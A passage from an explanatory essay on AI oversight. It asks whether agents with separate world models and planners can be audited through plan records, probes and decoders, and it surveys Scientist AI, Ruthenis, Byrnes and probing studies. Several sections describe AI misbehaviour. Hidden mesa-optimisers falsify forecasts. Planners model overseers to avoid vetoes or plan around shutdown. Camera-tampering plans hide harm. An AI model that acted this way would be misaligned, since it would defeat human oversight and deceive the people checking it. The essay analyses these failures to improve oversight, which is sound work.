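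Ammann plans to extend the tools to physical systems such as energy grids. To handle gaps between the model and reality, the thesis proposes a monitor that would check whether new observations were consistent with the model, and some systems would have a backup controller to take over. If the robot slid in a way the model didn't allow, the monitor could raise an alarm, but perhaps too late to save the vase. As proofs grow, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

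### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors apply the idea of readability to an AI that isn't an agent. Their design, Scientist AI, appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It answers questions with probabilities and is meant to have no goals of its own. One part, its world model, generates causal theories that explain the available data. This is a broader use of the term than a predictor of the next state, although a causal theory can also predict the effects of an action. A separate neural network, the inference machine, answers questions by approximating an average over the theories:

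P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

A theory's weight, P(theory | data), is proportional to the probability it assigns to the data multiplied by its prior, which halves with each extra bit in the theory's description.

Suppose the robot's arm is about to brush against the vase. Under one theory, the vase is heavy and has a 5% chance of breaking. Under another, it is light and has a 90% chance. Both theories fit the data equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The averaged risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. A network that had learned only the first theory would output 5%, and a safety filter with a limit of 10% would let the robot continue. Anyone who read the two theories would also learn that the risk depends on the vase's weight, which is easy to check.

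Bengio and co-authors expect the theories to be readable because the prior favours compact explanations made of simple mechanisms with few variables each, as in human science. A "theory" could consist of the parameters of another neural network, but they regard that as a last resort because it would be very long. The prior therefore gives reason to expect readable theories only for phenomena that have a short, accurate explanation. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in specific domains.

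The paper accepts, however, that the inference machine's direct answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". It compares the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but predicts a splash by intuition. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but these would not record how the network reached its first answer.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is developing the design. In July 2026, it published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which announced a formal safety case by a team under Bengio. That paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the system into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and an Explainer, which proposes relevant statements in natural language. The Predictor can answer directly or average over the Explainer's statements,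 and the system can return those statements as an explanation.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls this an information bottleneck. Predictions have to pass through a causal structure that people can inspect, which should make goals harder to hide. That applies only when the system uses the Explainer, since a direct answer bypasses it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) gives a way to test whether the two methods agree. A well-trained Predictor should obey the law of total probability, so its direct answer should equal the weighted average over the possible explanations. If its direct answer about the vase were 0.05 while its explanations implied 0.22, the explanations would not account for the answer.

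The system also has to learn from text that contains errors and lies. Before training, a process called contextualization would turn a shop's claim that "this vase is unbreakable" into "the shop claimed that this vase is unbreakable". The Predictor would then estimate whether the claim was true. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this process but do not provide a finished algorithm.

Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such Predictors should be rare, and training would not directly favor them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The bound depends on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are. It also measures safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, the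 best estimate from the available data, so it has the same limitation as the proof about the vase. If nothing in the data suggests that rugs slip, even a perfectly honest Predictor may miss the danger.

Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for another agent by estimating the harm that agent's actions would cause, but like any outside veto, this would not explain the agent's choices. The Predictor could treat the agent's intentions as hidden causes and assign them probabilities, but it would be inferring them from evidence, as a person would. An agent built around the Predictor might be easier to understand, because Bengio and colleagues want any goal-seeking to take place in explicit, auditable code. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes the Predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, while critics doubt the approach would be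 as solid in practice and worry that it may arrive too late.

### Ruthenis's answer on aims

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis is more optimistic about the world models that AI systems learn for themselves. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis imagines tools that let people read and edit a very capable AI's world model, while its plans and values stay opaque. Ruthenis argues that such tools would be enough for robust alignment, and that the world model is the easiest part of the AI to read.

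One reason to expect an AI's world model to be readable is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so different minds should converge on similar ones. Another is that many parts of an AI have to use its world model. They can do so only if it stores concepts in a consistent format, and people who worked out that format could decode the whole model at once. Ruthenis sees no similar pressure on an AI's values or rules of thumb.

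The evidence from existing systems is mixed, as Ruthenis acknowledges. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there. But when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. A language model with a single, consistently organised store of facts should have passed both tests. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have failed to find the unified world model, or that one will form only in more capable systems.

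Even a perfectly readable world model would not reveal what the AI wanted. A robot that understands exactly what a vase is may want to protect vases or smash them. Ruthenis's answer is that people wouldn't need to discover the AI's aims, because they could use its concepts to give it new ones. The essay describes three ways to do this:

1. Fine-tune the AI so that it pursues a target expressed in its own concepts.
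2. Discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it.
3. Write a search procedure by hand that plans with the world model.

These options would not make an agent equally transparent. Fine-tuning might leave some of the old aims in place. A new policy trained in imagination would start without them, but it might learn an unintended aim of its own, as the CoinRun agent did. Only the third option produces a plan record and a written objective that an overseer can check. For the robot, engineers would find the variable for a broken vase, attach a penalty to it, and let their own planner choose the route. This option depends on Ruthenis being right that a general search procedure is simple enough for people to write.

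Ruthenis's 2025 *Research Agenda* avoids the question of aims by proposing a world model with no agent attached. The model would be written in a symbolic language, and people could use it to answer scientific questions, including how to align AI. Reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new area of physics at the same time. To build it, a process would search for the shortest program, in a language such as Python, that reproduces a large and varied body of data. Short programs have to state each general pattern once and reuse it, so Ruthenis expects them to be organised around meaningful concepts.

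The length limit is also meant to keep out neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each would add two megabytes to the program, while the vase rule takes a few hundred bytes. A network could still be chosen if no short program predicted the data as well. Extreme compression can make code cryptic, a problem Ruthenis expects engineers to manage.

Ruthenis responds to the objection that world models are inherently messy by noting that people understand complicated things by breaking them into simpler parts. This is suggestive, but Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that people may have only intuitive access to some of what they know. Ruthenis also responds to the objection that symbolic AI has a poor record, arguing that only the finished model has to be symbolic and that any process can be used to find it.

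That process does not exist yet. Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is learning a high-level concept from many examples of its parts, and Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is recognising a familiar concept in a new form, which Ruthenis understands informally but has not yet formalised. Learning a concept therefore requires examples that can be found only by already knowing the concept. The third problem is to break that circle by automatically sorting raw data into suitable examples, and Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for this.

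## The case that separating the model reveals little

Ruthenis hopes that learned world models will turn out to be readable. Several people doubted this in replies to Vendrov's forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. One of them, Steven Byrnes, thinks that agents with a separate world model could plausibly reach human-level ability, but he doubts that the separation would make their intentions easy to see.

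### A "big old pile of vectors"

The commenter Algon objected that LeCun's world model would still be a "big old pile of vectors", produced by the same kind of training as any other network. Engineers could calculate the cost of a predicted state without understanding what that cost meant in the model's own concepts. Algon agreed that researchers might find recognisable concepts among the vectors, but said the same was true of every current neural network. On this view, separating the modules only moves the unreadable part of the agent from the policy to the latent state.

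The objection weakens one of Ruthenis's two reasons for optimism, the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the structure of the world leads learning systems to certain concepts, a policy network should learn them too, so the hypothesis gives world models no special advantage. Ruthenis's other reason, the need for a consistent format, still holds because it applies only to a module that many other parts use.

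Reading the vectors once may not be enough, since a world model that keeps learning can change how it represents things. Byrnes raised this problem in the discussion of his 2023 critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, but its input is a latent state that training continues to alter. Suppose the robot's latent state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the vase is broken, the second is 1 if the curtains are open, and the guardrail cost is 5 times the first number. Further training could swap the two numbers and adjust the rest of the world model to match, leaving its predictions as accurate as before. The guardrail cost would then apply to open curtains instead of a broken vase. With the curtains closed, the short route would have a cost of 6 and the long one 10, so the robot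 would break the vase while the log showed a guardrail cost of zero. An overseer's probe would fail in the same way.

Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that these translators, and people, could keep up. The commenter thought the model's high-level concepts might have to stay almost fixed for five years at a time. That would keep the translators working, but the agent would learn new concepts slowly.

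Interpretability seemed to Byrnes "extraordinarily hard if not impossible in this approach", but he thought other approaches would be even worse. This concedes part of the advocates' case, because they claim that a planner should reveal more than a policy of equal ability. Byrnes later explained that even if the world model and the critic are each a mess of a trillion unreadable numbers, engineers know where each one is stored, what role it plays and how training updates it. They can use that knowledge to intervene in ways that would not be possible with a single undivided network.

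Making an AI somewhat easier to understand may still be of no practical use. When someone argued in a later exchange that a world model should be easier to understand than a world model combined with a policy network, Byrnes compared this to preferring a 100 km asteroid to a 150 km one, when either would kill everyone. He imagined a world model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan was a list of a few thousand node numbers, and asked how anyone would find out whether that plan would kill 200 million people. He also estimated that a person consults and edits their own world model about five times a second. If a human-speed AI did the same, human review of every step would slow it by orders of magnitude, and an automatic reviewer would need a way to tell what a plan would do, which is still missing.

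This is a strong argument against expecting to read everything in a plan. It is a weaker argument against checking for a particular hazard, since engineers can train a probe to detect broken vases without labelling every node. But probes are hardest to train for the outcomes that matter most, because engineers can't produce examples of a real catastrophe.

### Whether the modules do what their names suggest

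An overseer who reads predicted states also assumes that the module called "world model" only predicts. Vendrov worried that under joint training the configurator, as well as the world model, might learn what he called implicit policies. He thought some joint training was likely, because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules and would struggle if they were interchangeable black boxes.

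A commenter on Byrnes's critique expected the actor and the critic each to develop specialised world models and planning abilities, and advised ignoring the labels and looking at how engineers build and train each part. One ordinary failure would be an actor that learned to optimise something other than the critic's estimate. If a learned actor proposed only short routes, for example, the logged scores would be correct but would not explain why the long route was missing.

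A powerful predictor could also contain its own goal-directed search. Researchers call a trained network that carries out such a search a mesa-optimiser. Suppose a mesa-optimiser inside the robot's world model favoured the short route and falsely predicted that the vase would survive there. The short route would then score 6, and the planner would choose it. The plan record would show a reasonable decision based on a bad forecast, but not the search that produced the forecast. A single broken vase would look like an ordinary error, and only a pattern of errors favouring the same result would suggest another cause.

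In his 2021 essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes says he thinks a world model is unlikely to learn to plan ways of influencing the world if it learns only from its prediction errors. Training tends to strengthen a behaviour when a little of it improves the score and more of it improves the score further. An agent trained on rewards often benefits from a little planning, so training can turn a crude planner into a good one. A predictor gets no such benefit from planning to influence the world, because the answer is already fixed by the time it guesses. Byrnes does expect good predictors to search in a narrower sense, such as trying several ways of making a prediction and keeping the most promising. If they chose badly, they would predict poorly until training corrected them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on using language models as predictors, supports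 this view. It argues that because the prediction objective is simple, it poses the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, where inner alignment means getting a trained network to pursue the objective it was trained on.

The argument requires that the model's forecasts do not influence the data it learns from, and an overseer could accidentally violate that condition. In Byrnes's example, people secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Forecasts of a rise therefore come true more often than forecasts of a fall, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. The robot's overseer could cause a similar distortion by holding the vase steady whenever the model predicted a breakage. Without information about these rescues, the model would learn that the short route was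 safe. Byrnes's remedies are to give the model information about any intervention or to keep the results out of its training data.

Byrnes describes his optimism as slight. He is much more confident about world models that are not deep neural networks, since it is hard to know what a layer in the middle of a very deep network is computing. LeCun's world model would be a deep network. A world model that predicts people well also has to represent people with goals and plans, and Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that a simulated schemer could affect the system simulating it.

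A critic in the comments objected that training might produce a deceptive planner because it was the simplest network that could do the task, even if planning earned no reward. Byrnes answered that a predictor doesn't have to plan in the real world, so a network without that ability should be simpler. The critic thought that a network able to model the world and search over strategies might be able to plan without added complexity. Neither had evidence that settled the point.

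One reply to Vendrov gave a different reason for doubting that a second planner would emerge. Training favours search because search is powerful, but LeCun's agent already has a planner, so it has less need for another. The rejoinder was that each module might do its own job better by optimising something. Both points are plausible, and together they suggest that the pressure to develop search would be strongest where the built-in planner is weakest. If the planner simulates only four steps, the critic has to estimate everything after that, and it would do this better if it could look ahead. Hidden search may therefore be more likely to emerge in the critic than in a world model trained only to predict.

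### Plans that no audit has seen

Byrnes regards hidden planners as an exotic failure. He thinks the main danger is an agent whose planner and world model work as designed and together produce a harmful plan. Such a plan would at least appear in the plan record, but it might be unlike any plan people had checked before.

Beren Millidge explains why in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022). Direct optimisation works out the best response to each new situation when it arises. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from situations to good responses, then applies that mapping to new cases. Written for actions, the difference is:

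direct: a*(s) = the a that maximises J(s, a)

amortised: φ* = the φ that minimises the average of L(a*, f_φ(s)) over a set of solved examples

Here J is the score of action sequence a in situation s, f_φ is a network with adjustable numbers φ, and L measures how far the network's output is from a known good solution a*. A direct optimiser solves the first problem each time it acts, while an amortised one solves the second problem during training and then only computes f_φ(s). Reinforcement learning usually has no solved examples, so it relies on indirect substitutes. Decision-time planners are direct optimisers, and model-free and imagination-trained policies are amortised.

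According to Millidge, a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. A chess program that searches can play extremely well with only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortised player would have to learn from millions of games.

Suppose an overseer has audited a thousand of the robot's journeys and found that it never breaks the vase. Engineers then let the planner consider 5,000 candidate plans instead of 500, and it finds an eight-step route that pushes the vase's table in front of the fire exit. The vase stays intact and the total falls from 10 to 8. The network weights have not changed, and the thousand audits were all correct, but none covered blocked exits because the planner had never found a plan that blocked one.

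Byrnes extends the worry in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), arguing that reinforcement learning and search both tend to maximise whatever the programmer wrote, by means the programmer never considered. In one of his examples, an evolutionary algorithm produced a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board that won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. The example is good evidence that optimisation finds unforeseen means, but the search took place while the algorithm was developing the player, not each time the player moved, so it counts against policies shaped by rewards as much as against planners.

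A capable planner may also include its overseer in its world model. Vendrov accepted that a powerful enough agent could learn to model people's safety checks and avoid them, although he thought a transparent architecture would still give the defenders a big advantage. Byrnes argues that this requires no malice, because an agent that foresees being shut down will plan around it, much as a person who expects rain takes an umbrella. If a veto delays the robot, its search will favour plans that the overseer won't veto, and these could include plans whose harm is hard to see.

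Millidge expects amortised agents to be safer in this respect, because their behaviour should stay close to what they learned. He suggests that researchers could characterise that behaviour before deployment. But he says that current networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data, and an inaccurate response can be harmful. The CoinRun agent illustrates that an audit of a policy's past behaviour can miss as much as an audit of past plans.

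A planner that produces a new route also records the new plan, whereas a policy that behaves strangely outputs only the action. The sceptics' argument is therefore a good reason not to certify a planner from a sample of old plans, but it is not a reason to avoid checking each new plan, provided the checker can read the plans as fast as the planner produces them.

Many real agents combine the two approaches, and Millidge thought advanced AI would most likely be a mostly amortised hybrid. AlphaGo, for example, uses learned networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate how good a position is without further search. Its search record would show how it chose among the moves it considered, but not why the networks had suggested those moves. Amortised networks might also learn to search internally. Millidge thought this would be difficult for networks that process each input in a fixed number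 of steps, though he was unsure and said new architectures could change his mind. An agent that plans internally, like the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues studied, could find unforeseen ways to reach its goal, just as a decision-time planner does, but would leave no record of its plan for an overseer to check.

### Facts missing from the readable output

Even an accurate, readable prediction can leave out information the model contains. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, combined with a planner that looks for futures that seem good to people. Some plans might succeed by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal state could then contain information about the tampering while the predicted images showed nothing wrong. For the robot, a decoder might show an intact vase because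 the plan included turning the camera towards a photograph of one. A probe might find the missing fact, but if people trained it only on cases where the cameras were reliable, it could learn to report what the cameras would show instead of what had happened. The Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Decoding more of the picture would not solve that problem. Policies may also contain knowledge that their actions don't reveal, so the objection limits what a plan record can offer but doesn't show that a policy would offer more.

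### The factual questions in dispute

Advocates and sceptics agree that a decision-time planner produces something that can be logged and that a learned latent state has no labels of its own. They disagree on these questions:

- Can people read the outcomes they care about from a learned world model's predicted states, and do their probes still work after the model has learned more?
- Does a world model trained alongside a planner remain a forecaster, or does it start to influence which actions the agent takes?
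- Do the logged plan and the written objective determine the action, or do the critic and other learned parts often outweigh them?
- When a planner searches harder or finds an unfamiliar plan, are the predictions for that plan as accurate as the model's predictions usually are?
- Do world models contain important facts that decoders and probes fail to report?
- How much could an overseer learn about the aims of an equally capable model-free policy by using probes and behavioural tests?

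## Whether people can read a learned model's predictions

An overseer can read "vase broken" from a predicted state only if the state contains that fact, which depends largely on how engineers trained the world model.

### What each training target preserves

Overseers have the best chance of reading a model's predictions when the model is trained to reconstruct the observed image from its latent state. If the latent state omits a vase, the reconstruction gets those pixels wrong, and training penalises the error. But the penalty can be tiny, because the vase might cover only 20 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, or less than 0.5%.

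Some newer models instead predict embeddings, the latent states that a network computes from images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. The main training loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. A second term pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which rules out Zhu's extreme case, where the network turns everything into the same vector. Neither term requires the embedding to represent the vase, and the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. The model also plans without a reward or a decoder. People supply an image of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose final predicted embedding is close to that image's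 embedding. A record of its plan would consist of vectors and distances.

A model that learns only to predict future cost can discard even more. Like the Q function in the vase example, it can represent six steps with a broken vase and eleven steps with no breakage as the same latent state without losing accuracy. If nobody wrote a penalty for breaking the vase, this training does not push the model to represent the vase at all, and the plan record would not list the breakage even as a side effect. MuZero is the best-known planner with a model of this general type. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that such training emphasises information relevant to value.

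Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, measured the effect of the training target across six simulated robot tasks. They added moving objects that did not affect the task (a dot and a bar in one task, two grey boxes in each of the others). They then trained linear probes to read the positions of these objects, along with the state of the robot and the objects it was handling. The scores are R² values, where 1 means the probe is always right, 0 means it does no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse.

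| Model | What shapes the latent state | Robot and task objects | Irrelevant moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecWAM | Reconstructing images | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Dreamer | Reconstructing images | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| LeWorldModel | Predicting embeddings | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| LeWAM | Predicting embeddings and actions | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Neither of the models that predict embeddings kept the irrelevant objects in a form that a linear probe could read. The paper counts this as a success, on the grounds that a robot shouldn't waste capacity on them. Reconstruction did not guarantee that a model kept these objects either. Dreamer's score for them was 0.81 on one task but no higher than 0.23 on any of the other five, even though they were grey boxes larger than the objects the robot had to handle.

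The robot can break a vase, unlike these boxes. Training on many breakages would push an embedding model to represent the vase, since breakages would affect what it had to predict. If the training data came from a careful robot that never touched a vase, the model could leave the vase out of its representation.

A decoder added after training doesn't recover information missing from the latent state. Hegde and colleagues trained one on the finished LeWAM model and found that it sometimes drew the grey boxes in the wrong place, which they attribute to the decoder "hallucinating". A decoder that had learned that rooms usually contain intact vases could mislead an overseer in the same way. Engineers can instead train the decoder together with the model, as *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) does for Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. That can encourage the latent state to keep visible details,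 but it also changes the model the overseer wanted to read.

### Probes of two Atari world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models that learn to generate images, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Both normally generate imagined experience for training a policy, so they don't produce a record of plans. They are still a good test of whether people can read a world model's latent states.

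Zhang took 10,000 frames each from the games Breakout and Pong and obtained the true positions and scores from the game's memory. For every layer of each network, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. The best layers gave these R² scores on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks:

| Fact | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
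|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative, because a linear probe could also read both from the raw pixels. They therefore fail Li and colleagues' requirement that no equally simple function of the input should do as well. The result for the ball's horizontal position meets that requirement, because the probe on raw pixels did worse than guessing. The result for the vertical position also beats the raw pixels, but 0.58 is a poor score for something that determines when the ball reaches the paddle. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, linear probes for the ball's position scored 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98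 for DIAMOND.

The choice of layer and probe can greatly affect the results. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.91. An overseer who tried only the linear probe on that layer would have concluded that the information was missing.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Zhang shifted the hidden states in the fifth layer of IRIS along the direction each linear probe had found, and measured how much the predicted next tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Shifting along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as shifting along the ball's. This is limited evidence that the directions affect the predictions, because a large enough shift in almost any direction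 might change them, and the measure doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way. A more convincing test would shift the state to move the ball one square to the left, and check that the ball appeared there in the next predicted image.

### From the present to the future

These probes read the model's encoding of a frame that had already occurred. A plan record describes future states, and the model can lose information when it predicts them. For example, Zhang's probe read the Breakout score almost perfectly from IRIS, but *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, found that the score and the bricks were inconsistent between consecutive frames that IRIS predicted. DIAMOND's frames did not have these inconsistencies.

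Latent states can drift too. De Vries and colleagues found that the states MuZero predicted for a sequence of actions could diverge from those it computed from the corresponding observations. A probe trained on states computed from observations may therefore be inaccurate on predicted ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this drift in three models on simple control tasks. They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and compared the latent states it predicted with those its encoder produced from the real images. For a pole balanced on a cart, the R² after ten steps was 0.97 for LeWorldModel, 0.64 for DreamerV3 and 0.30 for TD-MPC2, a planner that learns from rewards and has no decoder. Agents using DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still solve their tasks, so good performance did not guarantee accurate predictions.

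The same study found that velocities were harder to read than positions. Relative to a probe trained on shuffled answers, errors were mostly between 0% and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. A single image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. For the robot, the arm's position shows whether it will touch the vase, but its velocity determines how hard.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used the true simulator as the world model and added noise to its transitions. Probes of the current state stayed perfect at every noise level, while the agent's reward fell. Checking a probe only on current states can therefore miss errors in the model's predictions.

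The overseer also needs forecasts for the plans that the agent rejected, and those may be the least reliable. Jinke He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly. MuZero partly compensates by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate when it searches, but this would not help an overseer who asks about an unusual alternative.

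### Running the same test on different models

It is hard to compare how readable different designs are when each research group writes its own code for its own model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldModelLens, an open-source tool meant to fix this. Every model has to provide the same four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, supply a starting state and sample a latent state. It also has to come with a list of any optional parts it has, such as a decoder, a reward predictor or a critic. Researchers can write a probe once and run it on any model that fits this interface.

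The tool has adapters for nine models. Six have a decoder: PlaNet, IRIS, three versions of Dreamer, and an early world model by Ha and Schmidhuber. TD-MPC2, Decision Transformer and I-JEPA have none, so an overseer would have to rely on probes or train a decoder separately.

One function, which would be especially useful for an audit, replays a recorded sequence while overwriting a chosen part of the latent state and shows how the model's predicted future changes. An overseer who had found the direction for "vase broken" could set it to "intact" and see whether the same route still had the lowest predicted cost. This is close to the test for an intended outcome, but it works only if the direction really represents whether the vase is broken and the planner searches again after the change.

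Logging is practical if engineers are selective. Challagundla and colleagues found that having the tool ready but inactive added about 12% to the time per step, while recording every activation made each step 6.7 times slower. They have yet to compare architectures, and demonstrate the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which predicts parts of images and takes no actions. They describe the software as an alpha version, and some of its adapters re-implement a model's architecture instead of loading the published weights.

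### When hidden variables are recoverable

Probing shows what one trained model contains. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines when training is certain to recover the variables that describe the world. LeJEPA trains a model to give related observations similar embeddings while keeping the overall distribution of embeddings Gaussian. LeWorldModel adapts this method to predict the effects of actions.

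The theorem imagines a world with N hidden variables z, such as positions and angles. An unknown process turns them into images, and the encoder turns the images into embeddings. Let h(z) be the embedding that results from z. A moment later the variables have changed to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the two moments are, and η is random Gaussian noise. LeJEPA looks for the h that minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) Gaussian. If z is itself Gaussian, the lowest possible value is 2(1 − ρ)N, and the encoder reaches it exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection.

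The proof works because distortion makes embeddings less predictable. Each embedding number can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1. The correlation between its values at the two moments is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear number has a correlation of 0.9. If half of it were quadratic, the correlation would fall to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855, so training favours the linear version.

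The converse also holds for worlds where the hidden variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each change is a predictable part plus independent noise. In these worlds, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal embedding is a linear function of the true variables. In simulations that met these assumptions, the embeddings matched the true variables with R² scores above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables.

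After a rotation, the embedding still contains all the information, but no single number in it corresponds to one true variable. Suppose the true variables are a, the vase's distance from the edge of its shelf, and b, how far the curtains are open, both measured relative to their averages. After a rotation by 45°, the embedding contains (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A room with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 1.41 and 1.41, while a room with a = 0 and b = 2 gives 1.41 and −1.41. The first number is the same in both rooms, so a reader can't tell from it whether the vase or the curtains moved. Adding the two numbers and dividing by √2 recovers a, and a linear probe can learn to do this from labelled examples.

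This partly answers Byrnes's worry that further training could swap the numbers for the vase and the curtains. Q allows such a swap, but under the theorem's conditions a retrained model would still contain both variables in linear form, and an overseer who had kept the labelled images could refit the probe. Until then, a guardrail attached to the old number would track the wrong variable.

Under the theorem, the agent will also choose the same plan in the embedding as it would with the true variables, provided the cost stays the same when all the variables are rotated together, as the distance to a goal does. A penalty for breaking the vase doesn't stay the same, because it singles out one variable. Engineers would first have to find that variable with a probe and apply the penalty to the probe's output. The theorem doesn't cover "vase broken" anyway, because a yes-or-no fact isn't Gaussian.

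How the agent collects its data also matters. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the random process in the theorem, linear recovery of the angles rose from an R² of 0.67 at ρ = 0.30 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. They then used frames from 10,000 episodes of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. With consecutive frames, a linear probe scored 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other. With frames eight steps apart, which gave the best results, it scored 0.80 and 0.78. In every case, at least half of the variation in the embeddings could not be predicted linearly from the true angles.

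The agent's data violated several of the assumptions. The angles weren't Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. The paper recommends collecting data with something close to a random walk, but a robot that moves at random in a room with a vase will break things. If the robot moves competently instead, its model will rarely see what a broken vase looks like. A simulator could supply these missing cases if its vases broke realistically.

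The theorem covers only the encoding of the current state. An agent still has to learn how its actions change that state, and the models tested by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider often got this wrong.

### Separating the variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the remaining rotation without labels. A Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation, so the embeddings alone can't show which rotation is right. The method therefore uses how the embeddings relate to the images.

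Suppose moving the vase changes two pixels by 1 each, and moving the curtains changes two other pixels by 1 each. If the embedding has one number for each object, there are four links between numbers and pixels. Rotating the embedding by 45° makes each number affect all four pixels by 0.71, which gives eight links. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest links. In practice, it estimates how much each pixel changes with each embedding number around a sample of images, then minimises the sum of the absolute values of these changes. It uses a sum because a sum is easier to optimise than a count. In this example, the sum is 4 before the rotation and about 5.66 after it.

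The theorem behind the method needs three assumptions:

- The embedding already matches the true variables up to a rotation, as it does under LeJEPA's Gaussian conditions.
- No two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels (or whatever else the sensors measure).
- The effects of different variables on a pixel don't cancel out, meaning that no fixed weighted sum of them is zero in every situation.

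The second assumption is fairly mild. A lamp that brightens the whole picture affects all of the vase's pixels, but it also affects others, so DSReg can tell the lamp and the vase apart. If the vase's tint and glossiness changed exactly the same pixels, DSReg could not separate them and would recover a mixture of the two.

When the assumptions hold, each number corresponds to one true variable, though its sign and its place in the list are arbitrary. People still have to find out which number describes the vase and whether a higher value means nearer the edge or further from it. They could check which pixels each number affects, which should be much easier than interpreting a number that affects everything. An overseer could then change one variable at a time, as several of the audit steps require.

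In simulated tests, recovery was nearly perfect when the variables affected different sets of pixels and failed when two variables affected the same set, as expected from the theory. With image encoders trained from scratch, DSReg matched a benchmark method that had access to the true labels. It did worse on one external set of rendered shapes, where the embeddings only partly met the first assumption. Zheng and colleagues tested the method only on simulated or rendered data, not on a physical robot. The random-walk requirement also applies to DSReg, because an encoder that hasn't recovered the variables up to a rotation is the wrong starting point for it.

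### What people understand from the pictures

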